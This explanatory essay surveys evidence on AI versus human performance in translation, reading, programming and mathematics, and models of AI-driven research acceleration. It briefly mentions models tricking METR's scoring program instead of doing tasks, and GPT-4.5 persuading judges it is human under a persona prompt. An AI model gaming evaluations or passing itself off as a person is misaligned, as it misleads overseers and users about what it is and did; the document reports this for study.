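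### The trend, and the 2026 contest

In 2024, human translations were in the top group in seven of 11 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). A year later, they were in the top group in six of 15. The fall could reflect improving machines, but the later contest also used a different set of languages and harder texts, so the two results are not directly comparable.

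The 2026 contest is less useful for comparing people with machines, because the organisers' plan for WMT26 (2026) left many language pairs without a human translation and encouraged translators to start from a machine's draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with a program that looks for errors. In its ranking, human translators who had corrected a machine's draft came first or second in all six pairs they entered, while those who had worked from scratch came 13th on average.

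If that ranking is right, the best results still need a person, but a person working without a machine is no longer competitive. The ranking may be wrong, because a program could score text higher simply for having begun as machine output. Automatic scores have been unreliable for good translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested several standard ones on translations from the 2025 contest and found them little better than chance at picking the best of eight. Language models that compared two translations at a time did much better, though they still agreed only loosely with human judges.

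### Sentences chosen to defeat machines

Ordinary texts may now be too easy to distinguish the best systems from good translators. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 examples that machines get wrong, in 109 languages, from hundreds of contributors. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translator has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "nurse", and these nurses must be men because they hold a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all chose a feminine word.

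Each example comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy, such as avoiding the feminine word for "nurse". A language model then checks each translation against the rules. On a selection of 911 especially hard examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing about 40%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed about a third. The human translations passed about 99%, but this figure means little because contributors wrote both the translations and the rules, and an example qualified only if the human version passed and at least eight of ten machines failed.

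A fairer comparison comes from 22 bilingual judges who had not written the examples. Before reading the rules, they scored the human translations at 81.4 and Gemini's at 77.0, a modest difference even though the sentences had been selected because machines fail at them. After reading the rules, they scored the human translations at 90.8 and Gemini's at 68.1. The judges may have overlooked real errors at first, or the contributors may have cared about details that other speakers consider minor.

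Another experiment suggests why the models failed. On average, they passed 7% of the examples, but they passed 90% when the researchers included the rules in the request. When the models had to write their own rules first, they passed only 13%. Some rules practically give the answer away, for example by explaining that *babka* means a pastry in this sentence. Still, the models usually knew the language well enough to write a correct translation. They had trouble noticing what made the sentence difficult, which is a large part of what a good translator does.

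The results also bear on Translated's argument that translation requires a model of reality. A version of Lara passed about 2%, far fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, although professionals preferred Lara 3 in Translated's own blind tests. Hard sentences may require the broader knowledge and reasoning of a general model, even if a specialised engine is enough for ordinary ones. If so, Translated's argument is stronger for the last few errors than for the many easy ones, which account for most of its trend line.

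### Reading comprehension

Tests of English reading comprehension don't stay useful for long. In 2018, researchers led by a New York University group released GLUE, a collection of nine tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers with brief training averaged 87.1, and models overtook them in about a year. In 2019, the researchers replaced GLUE with a harder collection, SuperGLUE, on which people averaged 89.8. Systems from Microsoft and Google passed that score in January 2021.

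Models sometimes got high scores without understanding the sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested BERT, a leading model of the time that did very well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When given pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", BERT usually answered that the second follows from the first. It had learned that sentences with the same words tend to agree in meaning, which was true often enough in its training data to earn a high score.

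Direct comparisons with people showed similar weaknesses a few years later. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) put 40 short questions to seven models and 400 people. A typical question was whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. People answered 89% correctly, while the models as a group did no better than chance. GPT-4, the best of the models, answered 83% correctly but sometimes changed its answer when asked again.

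Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones score close to the maximum on tests of this kind. People scored 97.6% on a small sample of Belebele's English questions, while the 25 models in the November 2026 study averaged 98.8%. With scores this high, a few ambiguous questions or careless answers can determine which group comes out ahead, so the difference of about one point does not show that models read better than people. However, multiple-choice questions about short English passages can no longer distinguish a good reader from a leading model.

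### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge can tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages, as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results from the three-party version, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. The judges were 284 students and online volunteers, and each conversation lasted five minutes.

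GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Without those instructions, it fooled them 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, fooled them 23% of the time.

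Since the same model passed or failed depending on its instructions, the test seems to measure social style at least as much as understanding. Many judges asked about the other person's day or opinions, and a model can answer such questions plausibly with little knowledge or reasoning. The result is strong evidence that people can't reliably recognise AI in a short chat. The test would be much harder if an expert had an hour to ask difficult questions.

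### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A reader who understands a question should also be able to tell when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the firm's "hallucination rate" is the share where the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

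Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November 2026. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and admits ignorance on 16. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers.

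The firm tests models against each other and not against people, who also guess. But leading models vary widely in how much they guess, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model and is not an unavoidable consequence of predicting text. Guessing also matters in practice, because a model that guesses may produce a fluent sentence that nobody thinks to check, whereas a translator who meets an unknown term can ask the client.

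### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Some researchers hold that no test score could show that a language model understands. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued this with a thought experiment. Two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. This works as long as they only chat. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

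Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the words, so they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn that relation, however much text it is given.

In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that most of what people and animals know is never put into words. For example, a child learns by watching and dropping things that an unsupported cup falls. LeCun expects models that learn only from text to remain shallow, and wants to build systems around a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it.

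Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. To understand "postage stamp", for example, a person has to connect it with letters, payment and post offices, and a description can supply those connections. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing anyone could see or touch. If a model's internal states relate to one another roughly as human concepts do, it has captured an important part of meaning. On this view, one has to examine those states to tell whether a model has done so, because knowing that it learned from text is not enough.

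Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's words may refer to real things even though the model has never seen them. Many philosophers think that a word refers to something because of its history in a community of speakers, whatever the individual speaker knows. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because the word comes to them from people who can. The text that trains a language model also comes from people who were talking about real things, so the model's words may refer for the same reason.

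Bender and Koller's bear example predicts how models will behave, and the prediction has not held up well, because today's models can give sensible advice on improvised weapons. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that the internet describes many bear attacks, so the question is no longer new to the models. But this answer makes the prediction hard to test, because a critic can attribute any success to similar text in the training data. LeCun's claim is easier to test, since it implies that models will fail at tasks that depend on physical knowledge missing from text.

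Researchers can also look for a world model inside a network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. So a system can build a model of a simple world from sequences of symbols alone. The physical world is far more complicated than an Othello board, and the experiment does not show how far the method extends.

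No experiment can decide whether understanding *requires* an intention to communicate, or contact with the things that words describe. Two researchers could agree on everything a model does and on how it works inside, and still disagree about this because they define "understanding" differently. This dispute is easily confused with the one over what models can do, as in an example from the freelance translator Rachel Melzi, whom Language Log quotes. A machine had translated *il popolo* ("the people") as "the working class" in an article about the difference between those terms. Melzi concluded that to avoid such mistakes completely, machines would have to understand the text instead of working with probabilities. A test could show whether newer models still make the mistake, but whether a model that translated the term correctly would understand the article depends on the definition of understanding.

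The octopus, which learns from text alone, has also become a less accurate picture of current AI. Many leading models now train on images and sound as well as text, though this does not give them bodies or intentions. WMT's 2025 contest supplied screenshots and audio recordings along with the words.

### Average readers, professionals and the best experts

The claim that AI matches people at language is probably true if "people" means average adults and "language" means reading and writing in a widely used language. Leading models answer ordinary comprehension questions about as well as people do, and they work in far more languages than any person knows. Most AI engineers are ordinary readers too, so AI has largely caught up with its makers at language, though not uniformly. For example, a bilingual Czech would be unlikely to make the mistake of attributing the men's world record to two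 women.

Whether machines translate better than professionals depends on the language and the judge. The best machines of 2025 outscored agency translators in Chinese, Russian and Serbian, but scored lower in Japanese, Estonian and Icelandic. The strongest evidence for the machines is the Chinese result, which was judged by professional translators or linguists, and the recheck in Serbian. The Chinese evidence is weakened because the judges agreed little with each other, and the Serbian recheck relied on one researcher's reading of 40 documents.

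Nobody has shown that AI matches the best expert translators. WMT compares machines with competent agency work, and its method of counting errors would probably miss much of what makes an outstanding translation better than a correct one. Specialised texts are also difficult for AI. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts assessed AI translations of the ancient physician Galen and found that critical errors were most likely in passages with rare terms, where readers most need an expert. Trombetti's prediction that machines will beat top translators in the ten biggest languages within the decade is therefore still open. Testing it would require translators of that standard, enough time for them to do their best work, and judges who can tell the difference.

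## Tests of AI against programmers and researchers

Surpassing AI's makers at programming is harder than matching them at reading, but easier to test, because a program can check whether code works. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Like Translated, METR times professionals at work, but it has them do the whole task themselves to find out how hard the task is.

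### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its time-horizon method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West, with coauthors including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR wanted a single scale for both early and recent models because a typical benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models fail nearly all of it at first and pass nearly all of it a few years later, so researchers then need a new benchmark with a different scale.

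The first step is to collect tasks of very different lengths. David Rein, a co-author, gave examples in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. In one of the shortest, which takes a few seconds, the model picks the file most likely to contain a password. Writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest, which takes about eight hours, is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it in an unknown way.

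To time the tasks, METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates.

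Next, the model attempts each task six times, with tools for running code, and a program scores the results. Staff also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and often much shorter.

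A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still consistently succeed or fail at particular tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is measured by how long people take, and AI agents are usually several times faster when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

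Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose because other benchmarks already test it. He said models could answer olympiad questions that very few people can and still fail at fairly simple errands: "they're geniuses in some sense, but they're kind of idiots still". He sees task length as a rough proxy for the number of steps a task requires, and so for the ability to carry work through, though he admitted that this was speculative.

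### From two seconds to a work week

The newsletter Understanding AI puts the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at about two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes by March 2025, and the original paper found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months over that period.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, still much shorter than the long-run figure.

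| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally, because the test was nearly too easy for the model. METR can locate the 50% point only if a model fails enough tasks. Once the model passes most of the longest ones, many curves fit the results about equally well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

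In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its time horizon was "at least 16 hours". When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

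Adding longer tasks will solve the problem only temporarily. Timing three experts on a month-long task takes three months of skilled work and yields a single data point. If METR estimates the times instead, the horizon depends increasingly on guesses.

### How far to trust the trend

Outside reanalyses suggest that METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than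 the times from successful attempts suggest.

The doubling time could still be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Doubling the time a task takes people may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that could do 3-minute tasks could therefore reach 30-minute tasks with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required much more.

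This makes the progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 look more impressive than it was. This problem does not affect the progress since then. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve in just under a year, doubling about every three months. Even with the lowest value in the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about five months, still shorter than the original seven.

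METR's method also sets the same 50% mark for tasks of every length, although people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead finds the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human contractors. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend suggested that AI would reach human level in 2026 or 2027. This comparison with people is fairer, but it depends on where the success rates of the model and the contractors cross as tasks get longer. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a tiny change in either moves the crossing a long way. The contractors may also give up on a long task that they would finish in a real job.

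### Extending the line to a month

A simple extrapolation starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and assumes one doubling every 105 days, close to the pace in the November update. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 10.4 times as long. Reaching it takes log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings, or about 355 days. On this trend, AI would reach a month of full-time work in March 2027.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
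|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 301 days | January 2027 |
| 105 days | 355 days | March 2027 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 443 days | mid-2027 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 663 days | early 2028 |

The results so far roughly fit the 105-day line, which passes 40 hours in early August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, in use by September, can do tasks of about that length.

How soon AI reaches a one-month horizon depends less on the starting point than on the pace. If the true horizon in March was 2.3 times shorter than 16 hours, AI would need 1.2 more doublings, or about four more months. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, AI would need about ten more months. A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks in METR's collection.

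METR also tested whether progress is exponential or hyperbolic by fitting both kinds of curve to the data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. One of the paper's authors commented that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI with fully general ability would have an infinite horizon. The paper left this out, the author said, because nobody knew whether each doubling would be 10% or 20% quicker than the last. Doubling times have since shortened, as hyperbolic growth would require, but a single change to a steeper exponential would also shorten them. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is no shorter than the 89 days METR found in January. Growth is therefore faster than before 2024, but there is no clear sign that it is still accelerating.

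### What clean tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so that they are fair to people and machines. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the software for years might need only 20 minutes, because they already know where the problem is. Real jobs also involve colleagues, vague requests and goals that a program cannot score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

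SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. A model proposes a change, and automatic tests check it. METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found that none met the institute's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability, so high benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

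*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. In another comparison, the best models on 1 September had an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

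These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam did not have METR horizons for the models and estimated them from scores on Epoch's index. Everyday work may also include requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would be very short even if it handled the possible requests well. Still, the gap is large and agrees with what METR found on messy tasks. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a company can hand an AI a week of an employee's ordinary work.

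### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps in ordinary work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers still believed AI had made them faster.

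At the time, the best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's clean tasks. The two results are compatible because the developers knew their projects so well that they could often do in minutes what would take a newcomer an hour. They also had to explain the task to the AI and check its work. The trial was small and tested tools that developers have long since replaced.

METR (2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 software projects and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

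METR concluded in February 2026 that the estimates were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30–50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it.

A trial understates the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer leaves three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, it includes only two that AI speeds up and five that it doesn't, and the measured saving falls to 14%.

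Lower pay made the problem worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial but only $50 in the second, so developers had less reason to put up with working without AI. Timing the work was also difficult, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy. One developer did not finish any of the no-AI tasks.

METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value it, though the first trial gives reason to doubt their estimates of how much time it saves. METR has considered shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI either always or never. That would prevent developers from selectively holding back tasks, but even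 more of them might refuse to take part.

The trials also differ from the time-horizon tests in that they compare people who use AI with people who don't. An AI can make a programmer faster without being able to replace one. Faster programming may not speed up a whole company, since programming is only part of the work.

### Contests and mathematics

AI has beaten people most clearly on problems with a definite answer. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university students. The best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system received the same problem statements as the students and chose for itself which answers to submit. But people had written the problems, made sure each could be solved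 within a few hours, and prepared the tests used to check the answers. The resources were also unequal, because the three students on a team share one computer.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model works on these problems without help, but mathematicians chose each question, knew its answer, and worded it so that a computer could check the result.

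Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

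People guided this work more than they had guided the contest or benchmark runs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of directing the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore a joint achievement, which shows that AI can contribute steps no mathematician had found, but not that Claude would have found a workable approach without an expert.

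Most AI engineers could not win the ICPC or solve a Tier 4 problem, so AI had already surpassed nearly all of them at these tasks before the Riemann proof. But these tasks are self-contained puzzles, and engineers spend much of their time on other work, such as finding out why a training run failed or deciding whether a small gain is real.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

In all three cases, people chose the problem, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. No computer can immediately check whether a problem was a good choice, and it may take years to find out.

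This difference affects how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its checked attempts, has driven the gains in code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is slow to appear and experts may disagree about it.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

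Designing tests is part of METR's job, so the first result is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace its researchers. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving, because nonsense and a design that is almost good enough would both score zero. A model may also lack the researchers' knowledge of which tests METR already has and which questions matter to them. A new hire would have the same disadvantage, but could spend weeks learning from colleagues.

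Good judgement may develop more slowly than skill at set problems, or it may follow once models have more background and more practice at long projects. The time-horizon trend doesn't show which is right, because nearly all the tasks used to measure it came with a goal already chosen.

AI can change how people do research even if it never learns to choose research questions well, because people can choose the goals and leave a growing share of the remaining work to AI. Much of the work in an AI laboratory consists of set problems with a measurable answer, such as making a routine run faster on the same chips or lowering a model's error with the same data. The programmer geohot reports that Gemini outperforms him at one such task, writing kernels.

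## Models of AI that improves AI

If AI takes over more of this work, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. The statistician I. J. Good argued that this was bound to happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
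2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first three steps are hard to fault, since one is a definition and another follows from it. The last step, which Good left implicit, is the weak point. Even if every machine designs a better one, the gains may shrink. If each machine is 10% better than its designer, ability grows more than tenfold in 25 generations. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no machine will be more than about 21% better than the first.

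In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He used "AI" to mean a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. He argued that there will be AI before long, because nature has already produced human intelligence and a machine could in principle match it. He expected AI+ soon after, because people can extend the methods that produced AI, and AI++ soon after that, because AI+ will be better than people at designing its successors.

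Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building the machines, or a decision to prevent them. In *The Singularity*, "before long" might mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so a person could accept the whole argument and still expect nothing unusual by 2030.

Chalmers made Good's missing step explicit as the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out a series in which each improvement is smaller than the last. As evidence, he suggested that Alan Turing's abilities were not so far above the average, yet they helped give the world the computer, while the average person designs nothing of that importance. The example shows that a little extra ability can matter a great deal at one moment in a technology's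 history, but it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement, when the easy discoveries have already been made.

Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. Replying to 26 commentaries, he said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it. Economists have since examined the thesis using a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general.

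### Harder ideas against more researchers

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dS/dt = c · L^λ · S^(1−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is ½, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives software's growth rate, c · L^λ · S^(−β). If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate, unless more researchers join in.

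If people do the research and their number grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at λ/β times that rate, where the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of research. Economists call λ/β the returns to research, *r*. For AI software, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *kS* for some constant *k*, and software's growth rate becomes

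c · k^λ · S^(λ−β).

This rises with *S* only if λ is greater than β, so that *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Each improvement then adds more research power than the next one requires. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows, even though AI does all the work.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(−0.2) = 0.87 times as long as the one before it if *r* = 1.2, and 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as long if *r* = 0.8.

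| Doublings completed | Months taken if r = 0.8 | Months taken if r = 1 | Months taken if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 81 | 60 | 46 |
| 10 | 242 | 120 | 70 |
| 20 | 1,210 | 240 | 87 |
| Infinitely many | – | – | about 93 |

A small difference in *r* determines whether progress slows over a century or the series ends in under eight years. But even at an *r* of 1.2, progress accelerates gently at first, reaching ten times its starting pace only after nearly seven years, when software is 100,000 times as efficient.

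The model leaves out the jump that might come when automation is complete, before any feedback. Chan and colleagues estimate its possible size from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. Models on one research benchmark produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. If an AI as good as the best people needs no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company that now employs thousands would make much faster progress, although the 20 million would duplicate much of each other's work.

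### Estimates of r

Nobody has seen AI do all the research, so estimates of *r* come from the history of human-written software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared progress in five kinds of software with growth in the research behind it.

| Software | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 0.46–3.67 |
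| SAT solvers, which test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources | 0.25–3.10 |

Chess has the best data, and its central estimate is 0.83, which would mean slowing progress. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, concluded from this work that hyperbolic growth in software is plausible but that the evidence is not conclusive, which still seems a fair reading.

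Later estimates are mostly higher. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with *r* between about 1 and 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose 2025 analysis Chan and colleagues use, found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Their interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two areas extend well below 1.

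Some of the gap may come from Eth and Davidson's method, which divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. The method works if both have grown steadily for a long time, but *Estimating Idea Production* warns that it overstates the returns for chess, probably by a lot.

Measuring research input is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. If engineers in a neighbouring field also contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of *r* will be wrong. Companies now publish less of their research, so the count may also miss many of the most important contributors.

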